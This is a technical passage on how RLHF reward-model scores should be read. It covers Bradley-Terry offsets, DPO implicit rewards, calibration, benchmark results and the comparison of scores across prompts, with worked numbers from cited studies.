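Their description works better for a choice from a whole set of completions. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, gives the probability that a person picks y first from a set S:

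P(y first) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), with the sum over all y′ in S.

Taking logarithms gives log P(y first) = r(x, y) − log Σ exp(r(x, y′)). The score is the log-probability of being picked first, plus a constant that depends on the prompt and the other responses in the set. For the three Reddit summaries, the probabilities are 98.8%, 1.1% and 0.2%. Adding a fourth summary would lower all three probabilities without changing their scores.

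### Scores under other training targets

If developers train the same architecture on something other than choices, the number it outputs at the same token can have a quite different meaning. The last column of the table below shows whether the training target determines the prompt offset.

| Training target | What a single score estimates | Is the offset fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between pairs | Nothing by itself; a gap is the log-odds of a preference | No |
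| Human ratings from 0 to 4 | The average rating | Yes |
| Ordered levels of user feedback | The average level | Yes |
| Correct or incorrect | The log-odds that the answer is correct | Yes |
| Pairs, with a policy as the reward model (DPO) | How much more likely the policy makes the completion than the reference policy does | Yes, but not by quality |

**Human ratings.** In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on helpfulness ratings by minimizing the squared difference between the score and the rating. This pulls the score towards the mean rating, so a score of 3 is a prediction that annotators would give the response a 3 on average. Adding a constant to every score now changes the loss. For example, adding 1 to scores that match the mean ratings raises the average squared error by 1.

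Ratings are coarser than comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The NVIDIA team collected both kinds of label for the same responses, so they could compare the two methods fairly. On RewardBench, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model 91.5%, and one that gave more weight to strong preferences 92.7%. Their best model was the ratings model trained further with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss. It scored 93.7%, and 94.1% after another adjustment. The weighted loss does not constrain scores to the 0-to-4 scale, so this model's scores are no longer reliable as predicted ratings.

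*WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) uses real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model classified each user's next message as a reaction to the previous response, using four ordered levels: explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model estimates the probabilities that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected level. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

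This training method has the advantage of not assuming equal steps between levels, but the final score does assume them because it adds the three probabilities with equal weight. A step from rejection to error correction therefore counts as much as one from engagement to satisfaction. The team also left out responses that drew no clear feedback, and in an early sample about 82% of follow-up messages were neutral. So a score of 2.6 is the expected level among users who react, which may differ from the level of satisfaction among all users.

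If each training example is a single solution marked correct or incorrect, developers can train the network with a loss that makes the sigmoid of the score match the probability that the solution is correct. A score of 0 then means a 50% chance of being correct, and 2.87 means about 95%. Lambert's description of the score as the probability that a response is "of high quality" is nearly right for such a model if "of high quality" is replaced with "correct". The probabilities reflect the mix of problems and solutions in the training data, so they may be off for a policy that makes fewer mistakes.

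Some developers use the same labels to form pairs, with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Lambert points out that the result is still a Bradley-Terry model. Its scores have no fixed zero, and as in the typo example, no finite gap between the two scores is optimal, because the correct solution is always the chosen one.

**Direct preference optimization.** DPO does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy is

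π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt offset and cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO trains the policy directly by using the first term, called the implicit reward, in place of a score in that loss. The trained policy can then serve as a reward model, with the implicit reward as its score.

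An implicit reward of zero means that the policy and the reference policy give the completion the same probability. The offset is fixed because the policy's probabilities must add up to one, so the average of exp(r/β) over completions drawn from the reference policy is always 1. This is true whether a prompt's completions are all excellent or all terrible, so a reward of zero doesn't indicate how good a completion is. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training. Huang and colleagues found that the rewards of chosen and rejected completions then both generally fell, so a completion can have a negative reward even though people prefer it.

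Gaps between DPO's implicit rewards keep their Bradley-Terry meaning, but producing them takes large changes in probability. With the β of 0.05 that Huang's team used, a gap of 1 means training has multiplied the odds between the two completions by exp(20), or about 485 million. Over 50 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token. The team suspects this makes DPO harder to optimize than an ordinary reward model, which can change its score a lot through the reward head alone. In their experiments, the implicit reward was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on held-out pairs at all three model sizes.

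In statistics, a regressor estimates the average of an observed quantity from the inputs, though people sometimes call any reward model a regressor because it returns a real number. The ratings model is a regressor in the statistical sense because its score estimates the average rating. The *WildReward* model is too, if its levels are treated as the numbers 1 to 4. A model trained on correctness labels is a regressor once the sigmoid is applied to its score, because the sigmoid gives a probability, which is the average of labels coded 0 and 1.

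A Bradley-Terry reward model performs logistic regression on pairs of completions. Each label is 1 if a person chose the first completion and 0 if they chose the second, and the sigmoid of the first score minus the second estimates the label's average. No observed quantity has the score of a single completion, r(x, y), as its average, so the network that computes this score is not a regressor in the strict sense. The same is true of the implicit reward in DPO.

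### Which reward functions preference data can tell apart

The offset is one case of a more general problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function from reward functions to the data they would produce. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result.

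Adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt to a reward function r(x, y) does not change how well it fits preference pairs within prompts. The offset also doesn't affect which of several completions of one prompt scores highest, because it shifts all their scores equally. In theory, it doesn't affect the result of training with a KL penalty either. In the formula for the ideal policy, the offset multiplies both the numerator and the normalizer Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state this result as a lemma.

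*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) points out that the average score a language model will get on a prompt depends on the arbitrary offset, but finds that a simple model can predict this average well from the prompt alone. This shows that trained reward models have regular offsets, but it doesn't show that people's choices determined those offsets.

Skalse and colleagues prove their results for an agent that moves through a series of states and collects reward along the way. People compare two trajectories, and the probability of choosing one follows the Bradley-Terry formula applied to total rewards. If people can compare any complete trajectories, including ones with different starting points, the data determine every total up to one constant shared by all of them. In RLHF, the prompt corresponds to the starting point, but people compare completions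 only within a prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. If people can also compare fragments of trajectories, the data determine the totals exactly, because the empty fragment has a total of zero and comparing other fragments with it fixes the zero point.

The theory also implies that noisy choices carry more information than perfect ones. If people always chose the trajectory with the higher total, even infinite data would reveal at most the order of the totals. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, how often people choose the trajectory with the lower total reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and won't hold for many other forms.

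Choices between gambles would show how strongly a person prefers one completion to another, which ordinary choices don't. If a person is indifferent between completion B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's value to that person lies halfway between the other two. Skalse's team show that enough such choices determine the totals up to a constant and a positive scale factor, so ratios between gaps reflect how much the person cares. This is a version of a classic result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) lists choices between gambles among the methods worth studying, and reports that feedback on preference strength has already produced models that people liked more and that did better on preference benchmarks.

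These theorems assume infinite data, with so many choices for each pair that the exact probability is known. Public chatbot rankings come close. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 language models and 1.7 million comparisons, where each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. But in a typical preference dataset, each completion appears in only one comparison. One choice isn't enough to tell whether people would make it 60% or 99% of the time, so the network has to estimate the gap from other pairs that look similar. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can learn the right probabilities this way as the data grow, if the true reward varies smoothly with the text's features and training gets close enough to the best fit.

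## How well do score differences predict people's choices?

The difference between two completions' scores predicts which one people will choose and how often they will choose it. Both predictions can be tested on human choices that the reward model never saw in training. The simpler test is pairwise accuracy, the share of these held-out pairs in which the completion the labeler chose has the higher score. It ignores the size of the score difference. Random guessing gives 50%.

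Disagreement among labelers keeps accuracy below 100%. If 80% of labelers prefer completion A to completion B, a reward model that ranks A higher is wrong about one labeler in five. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of labelers in the majority, averaged over all pairs.

The rate at which labelers agree with one another is a rough estimate of this ceiling, but usually an underestimate. If 80% of labelers prefer A to B, two random labelers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that sides with the majority is right 80% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%, depending on how their disagreement was spread across pairs. It would be 72.6% if they were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if every pair split them in the same proportion.

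The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of the choices made by held-out labelers. They predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would have, though their accuracy could perhaps have been as much as 11 percentage points higher. The drop for held-out labelers was small, but OpenAI had hired both groups.

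Average accuracy can also conceal large differences between batches of data. The accuracy of Huang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter reward model ranged from 50.8%, barely better than chance, to 77.1% across batches of their summarization data.

### RewardBench 2

Benchmark designers can avoid the ceiling by choosing prompts for which one completion is clearly right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests that people typed to a chatbot. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with one right completion and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest.

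RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model scores the right completion above three wrong ones, rather than one as in the original RewardBench. Random guessing therefore gives 25% instead of 50%, and the task is harder. A model that ranks the right completion above any given wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because all three comparisons involve the same right completion. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

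The sixth domain, Ties, tests the order of the scores and the sizes of the gaps between them. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer. The model also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" would push a policy towards always answering "red".

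These are the results for three models in 2025, in percent:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 72.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 78.4 |

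The top model was a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, although Google's general-purpose model was much better at mathematics. Amazon's team used the third model in the table to train its shopping assistant. That model is very good at spotting answers that miss the question (Focus), but it picks the completion that obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" only half the time. The average score is therefore a poor guide for a developer whose prompts contain many such constraints.

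In RewardBench 2, a program decides which completion obeys the constraint, and two language models have to agree on which one is factually accurate, so it also doesn't test how well a model predicts people's choices. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark that includes a test on actual human choices. Peng and colleagues compared eight established reward models, which scored between 84.8% and 95.1% on the original RewardBench but predicted only 59.2% to 64.6% of the human choices in PPE. Athene-RM-8B came last on RewardBench and first on the human choices. It's unclear how much of the lower accuracy on PPE comes from disagreement among the people, but the change in Athene-RM-8B's ranking is a good reason not to read a RewardBench score as a measure of how well a model predicts what people like.

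### Does the size of the gap mean what it should?

Pairwise accuracy treats a score gap of 0.1 the same as a gap of 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should choose the higher-scoring completion 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 5. A reward model is calibrated if people choose at the predicted rates.

The easiest way to check a reward model's calibration is to sort held-out pairs into bins by score gap, then plot how often people chose the higher-scoring completion in each bin. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the logistic curve. Points below the curve show that the model is overconfident, because its score gaps are larger than people's choices justify.

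Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number. With n pairs in total, n_b of them in bin b, a mean predicted probability p_b and an observed frequency f_b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − p_b|.

Suppose the model's predictions average 60% on half of the pairs, and it is correct on 58% of them. On the other half, its predictions average 90%, and it is correct on 75%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.085, an average error of 8.5 percentage points.

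A reward model can have a low ECE without being informative. If it gives every prediction a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but it can't distinguish an obvious choice from a close one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore evaluates reward models mainly by log loss and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Both measures penalize uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. For pairwise comparisons, log loss is the Bradley-Terry training loss computed on new data.

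### Rescaling a gap

If the gaps are too wide or too narrow overall, Platt scaling can correct them without retraining the network. It replaces σ(gap) with

σ(a · gap + b),

and fits the two numbers a and b to a small set of labeled pairs by maximum likelihood. When the two completions come in no particular order, b should be zero, because swapping them has to turn a probability p into 1 − p. A value of a below 1 shrinks the gaps.

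The human and supervised summaries of the Reddit post about the girlfriend have a gap of 1.756, which gives a predicted preference of 85.3%. If a fit on new choices gave a = 0.5, a value invented for this example, the rescaled gap would be 0.878 and the prediction 70.6%. For the gap of 4.533 between the PPO summary and the human one, the prediction would fall from 98.9% to 90.6%. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the completions, so accuracy stays the same. It also can't correct a model whose gaps are too wide on law questions and too narrow on cooking questions, since a is the same for both.

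Peng and colleagues applied this method to WildReward, their model trained on users' reactions. They fitted a and b on half of the pairs from RM-Bench, another test with known right answers, and measured the error on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. Both figures describe the gaps after rescaling. They are also weak evidence about Bradley-Terry models in general, because WildReward learned from ordered levels of feedback.

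WildReward is more accurate when the gap between two responses' scores is wider. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, on a scale from 1 to 4, about half the pairs remained and accuracy on them was 87%. Accuracy on all pairs was 77% or 78%, depending on the size of the model, so it must have been near 70% on the other half. A developer could use the model's scores to decide the pairs with wide gaps and send the rest to a person or a stronger model.

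Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties domain, converted the four scores for each prompt into probabilities that each completion was the best, then pooled the probabilities and sorted them into ten bins. Better-calibrated models tended to have higher accuracy. The link was strong but imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a small error in these two domains can make a completion entirely wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

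Part of this link may come from how ECE is calculated. If a reward model's score gaps are so wide that it gives its top-scoring completion a probability of almost 1 and the other three almost 0, its ECE is about (1 − A)/2, where A is its accuracy. Among such models, the more accurate ones would have a lower ECE even though all were as overconfident as possible.

The formula in the paper's appendix divides each score by the sum of the four scores, but the Plackett-Luce model requires the exponentials of the scores, since raw scores can be negative. This may be only loose notation, which wouldn't affect the results. But if the probabilities were computed with the formula as written, they depend on the arbitrary prompt offset and aren't what a Bradley-Terry model predicts.

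Agnihotri and Kapoor give more direct evidence about one Bradley-Terry model, the Llama-based Skywork model that had the highest average on RewardBench 2. After Platt scaling with 100 labels, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.2% on RM-Bench, 3.0% on RewardBench 2 and 6.3% on JudgeBench, a third test with known answers. The probabilities computed from its rescaled score differences were therefore fairly close to the observed frequencies.

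Its scores for single answers, however, were poorly calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the sigmoid to each answer's score and treated the result as the probability that the answer was correct. These probabilities averaged 90%, but only 47% of the answers were correct. The ECE was 45.5%, as one might expect from a model trained only on comparisons. Rescaling the scores with 100 labels reduced the ECE to 7.3%, but a right answer still outscored a wrong one only 71% of the time when the two could come from different prompts.

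The researchers compared the Skywork model with their own company's "decision model", which reads a question about a response and returns a probability for each possible answer. The decision model was better at judging single answers, scoring a right one above a wrong one 81% of the time. The Skywork model was better at choosing between completions on RM-Bench (95.1% against 89.1%) and RewardBench 2 (89.4% against 85.2%). Each model did best on the kind of question closest to its training, although the decision model is also three times as large as the Skywork model.

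### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

The answer depends on how a developer uses the scores. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n completions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 completions on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark and the quality of the completions selected with it was 0.87.

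A reward model's benchmark score is a much weaker guide to results when the model is used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good ones, with averages close to that of a policy trained with DPO on the same preferences (60.3). A reward model with a high benchmark score could still train the policy badly if it had started from a different language model than the policy, or if its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

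Other studies also find that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to the performance of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among the best reward models of 2024, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) finds only a weak correlation between the accuracy of generative judges and the performance of the policies trained with them. The correlation was much stronger, at 0.947 on HelpSteer3, for a measure that also considered whether a judge's reasons were sound. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts the results of both best-of-n and PPO better than other benchmarks. Even so, a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the relationship between accuracy and policy performance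 "poorly understood".

A reward model that works well for best-of-n sampling can still fail in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models with different training losses did about equally well at picking the best of n completions. Under PPO, two of them soon made the policy worse because the policy learned to exploit their errors.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

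Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a partial explanation. Consider a simplified policy that stores one adjustable weight for each completion and turns the weights into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, training on the average reward changes the weight of completion y at the rate

π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x)),

where r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt. A prompt offset cancels here because it raises both terms in the bracket equally. The size of the gaps doesn't cancel. If the completions that the policy is likely to write all score between 2.00 and 2.03, every one of these rates is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the order is perfect.

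Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores of completions that the policy writes for one prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two such completions. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the gaps shrink to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth and the lower bound on training time rises about 4.6-fold. So training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and it can be fast with one that ranks nearly every pair wrong if that model scores one very good completion far above the rest.

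Multiplying every score by 100 would raise the variance without improving the reward model, so Razin's team first put all reward models in their experiments on the same scale. The remaining differences in variance depend on whether a model's wide score gaps are between completions that the policy tends to write or between ones it almost never writes. Training with the same reward model can therefore be fast for one policy and slow for another.

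To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. ArmoRM served as the gold reward model, meaning that its scores stood in for human judgment. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different shares of pairs written by the policy itself, and made another by compressing ArmoRM's gaps without changing the order. The table shows four of these six models and ArmoRM itself:

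| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on the dataset's completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

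Training on the model with compressed gaps raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the learned models worked better than ArmoRM's own scores, but with longer training the gains from learned models leveled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's completions. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

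The negative correlation may not hold in general, because it comes from a handful of models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow. High variance also doesn't help without accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the gold reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

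Some training algorithms rescale scores, which can enlarge small gaps. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of completions for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 then become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values that scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would produce. If the small gaps are mostly noise, GRPO enlarges the noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) objects that the division treats every score in the group as equally reliable. If all the scores in a group are equal, the formula divides by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that programs then set the result to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt.

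Groups without useful gaps are common in practice. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small policy on mathematics with a version of GRPO that skips the division, and in 57% of the groups the eight answers were either all right or all wrong. Their decision model had about half the calibration error of an ordinary judge built on the same language model (7.4% against 14.1%), measured on the policy's own answers. The policy trained with the decision model solved 76.8% of the test problems, compared with 75.5% for the policy trained with the ordinary judge, a difference that could easily be chance. They see the many all-right or all-wrong groups as one reason why better calibration helped so little. They didn't train a policy with a scalar reward model, so their results don't show whether calibrated probabilities make better rewards than scalar scores.

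### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group as Razin's paper, shows that some errors hardly affect training and a few speed it up. An error on a completion that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because the rate formula multiplies the error by that completion's tiny probability. Ranking two bad completions in the wrong order usually does no harm either, as long as both score below the policy's average, because both will lose probability anyway.

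A reward model's error can help training when a mediocre completion is much more likely than an excellent one. Suppose the policy gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time (true reward 0.5), an excellent one 1% of the time (reward 1) and a bad one 39% of the time (reward 0). The average reward is 0.31. By the rate formula, the mediocre answer's weight grows at 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007, so the policy shifts towards the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a 0, the average falls to 0.01. The mediocre answer's weight then shrinks at 0.006, while the excellent answer's grows at 0.010. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay near mediocre completions for an arbitrarily long time when the rewards are correct.

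Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but they also tested the idea on language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They changed the accuracy measure to weight each error by how much it would harm the policy in question. The new measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was still weak in some settings.

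## Can scores for different prompts be compared?

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model orders completions of the same prompt. Several uses of the scores depend only on this order, such as picking the best of n completions or deciding which of two answers to show a user. Comparing two language models by their average score is also valid if both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's offset affects both averages equally.

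Other uses put completions of different prompts on one scale. A developer may keep the highest-scoring 30% of a large dataset for further training, block every answer that scores below a fixed threshold, or rank language models that answered different prompts. The prompt offset can change all of these results. Suppose one reward model scores three answers to a cooking question and three to a law question, and a second reward model gives the same scores plus 4 points for every answer about law:

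| Answer | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cooking B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cooking C | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Law D | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Law E | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Law F | −2.5 | 1.5 |

The two models rank the answers to each question identically and predict the same preferences, so their Bradley-Terry loss is the same. But a developer who keeps the three highest-scoring of the six answers gets A, B and D with the first model and A, D and E with the second. With a threshold of 1.8, no answers about law pass under the first model and two pass under the second. The average score for law rises from −0.33 to 3.67, so a language model tested mostly on law questions would move up a ranking even if its answers were no better.

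### One reward model on three datasets

Real averages can differ by far more than 4 points. To choose prompts for the last training stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues ran Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on both responses of each pair in three public preference datasets:

| Dataset | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average length in tokens (chosen, rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 and 624 |
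| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 and 373 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 and 73 |

Rejected responses in the Arena data score higher on average than preferred responses in HelpSteer3. They also average 16.3 points more than preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. A 16.3-point gap between two responses to the same prompt would mean odds of about 12 million to 1 that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one, but the gap can't be converted to odds this way when the responses answer different prompts.

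Chang and colleagues warn readers to compare the scores only within a row, because the datasets don't share a zero point. HH-RLHF's responses come from older language models and are very short, so their low scores may reflect worse quality. The reward model may also favour long answers, or give low offsets to the kind of prompt HH-RLHF contains. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations. Anyone who merged the three datasets and kept the top-scoring half would probably throw out most of HH-RLHF, which supplies nearly half of the pairs.

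Amazon's team used the HH-RLHF prompts anyway, because trial runs on HelpSteer3 prompts had made the policy worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. Their reward still depended on where zero lies, because a length penalty lowered an overlong answer's score only if that score was positive. Adding 10 points to every score would therefore have made the penalty apply to more answers. Without the penalty, the shift would have had no effect, since GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean score.

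### Choosing the best 30% of a pool

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how badly the offsets harm a filter, using 378 prompts with four responses each from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset. One annotator rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. The filter keeps the 454 of the 1,512 responses that a reward model scores highest, and the average human rating of those 454 measures the quality of the selection. Random selection gives 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings gives 3.73, the highest possible value. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 3.20 and 3.33.

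The researchers then tried to remove the offsets. Two small language models wrote six new responses each to every prompt, and the mean score of these twelve reference responses became a baseline for that prompt:

centered score = r(x, y) − mean of r(x, y′) over the twelve reference responses y′.

An offset c(x) appears in both terms and cancels, and the order within each prompt stays the same. If the averages of different prompts differed only by arbitrary offsets, centering should have improved the selection. It made the selection worse for all six models:

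| Reward model | Training data | Mean rating, raw scores | Change after centering | Share of selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
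| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

The first model in the table, which Amazon used, lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection after centering. Centering replaced half of the responses it had selected. The new responses had a mean rating of 2.65 and the ones they replaced had a mean of 3.31, so the mean rating of the selection fell by 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33.

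The loss appeared at every cutoff from 10% to 70%. It also appeared on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. There, the share of selected responses that followed their instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The effect was weaker on summaries of news articles. For four of the six models, the selected summaries covered clearly less of the important content, but ArmoRM's selection didn't get worse. When two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated the HelpSteer responses directly, the losses were 0.10 and 0.22 points.

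Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also worked out where the raw scores fell short of the ideal 3.73. Taking the best possible number of responses from each prompt, while keeping each model's order within prompts, would have raised the mean rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. These numbers overstate what any real filter could gain, because the ideal selection favors responses whose ratings are too high by chance. Even so, nearly all the possible improvement would come from better comparisons between prompts, which RewardBench and similar tests don't measure.

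### Why would a free offset carry information?

The training loss did not constrain the offsets of the three models trained on pairs, yet removing the offsets hurt two of these models more than any of the others. It seems odd that subtracting an arbitrary quantity could do so much harm.

Part of the explanation is that centering removes more than the offset. A prompt's baseline is its offset plus the average quality of the reference responses, as the reward model scores it. On an easy prompt, the HelpSteer responses and the reference responses both tend to be good, so subtracting the baseline removes the quality they share. The centered score measures how much better a response is than what two small language models would write. A mediocre answer to a prompt those models answer badly can score higher than an excellent answer to an easy one. The selections shifted in this direction. After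 centering, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated responses.

The size of the loss also depended on which language models wrote the reference responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that no set of references isolates the offset. This weakens their experiment as evidence about offsets.

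There is more direct evidence that prompts' average raw scores are meaningful. The researchers split each prompt's four responses in half and compared the reward model's average score on one half with the average human rating of the other. The correlation across prompts was between 0.22 and 0.31 for the six models. Human ratings of the two halves had a correlation of only 0.38 with each other, so the models came fairly close to what one could expect.

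A plausible reason is that the network uses the same weights for every prompt, whether it is about cooking or law. If it learns to give low scores to answers that ignore the question, it will probably do so for all kinds of questions. Four such answers to one prompt would then all get low scores, although no comparison in the training data required this.

Shared weights make a common scale likely, but they don't guarantee one. A network can easily learn an offset that falls steadily as prompts get longer, and this offset doesn't affect how well the network fits comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Models do seem to learn something like this. On single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2, all 17 models tested scored responses to the longer half of the prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, though human ratings of the two halves hardly differed. A filter that pools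 such scores would discard some good answers just because the prompt was long.

### How much of the variation lies between prompts?

The variance in a set of scores comes partly from differences between the average scores of different prompts and partly from differences among responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for 26% of the variance in the human ratings but 45% to 65% of the variance in the scores of eighteen models. On HelpSteer2, they account for almost none of the variance in the ratings but 34% to 64% of the variance in the scores of the six main models.

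The human figures are uncertain, so this doesn't establish that most of what the scores add between prompts is noise. Errors in HelpSteer's single ratings hide some of the real differences between prompts, and corrections for this put the human share between 32% and 55%. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the responses to a prompt one after the other, so they may have graded them partly against each other, which would also hide differences between prompts.

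To find out where the variation comes from, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the HelpSteer2 responses again with different prompts in front of them:

- With a random wrong prompt, the scores of the six main models fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. A response scored higher with its own prompt than with any of four wrong ones 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.
- With a paraphrase of the right prompt, scores moved by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations.
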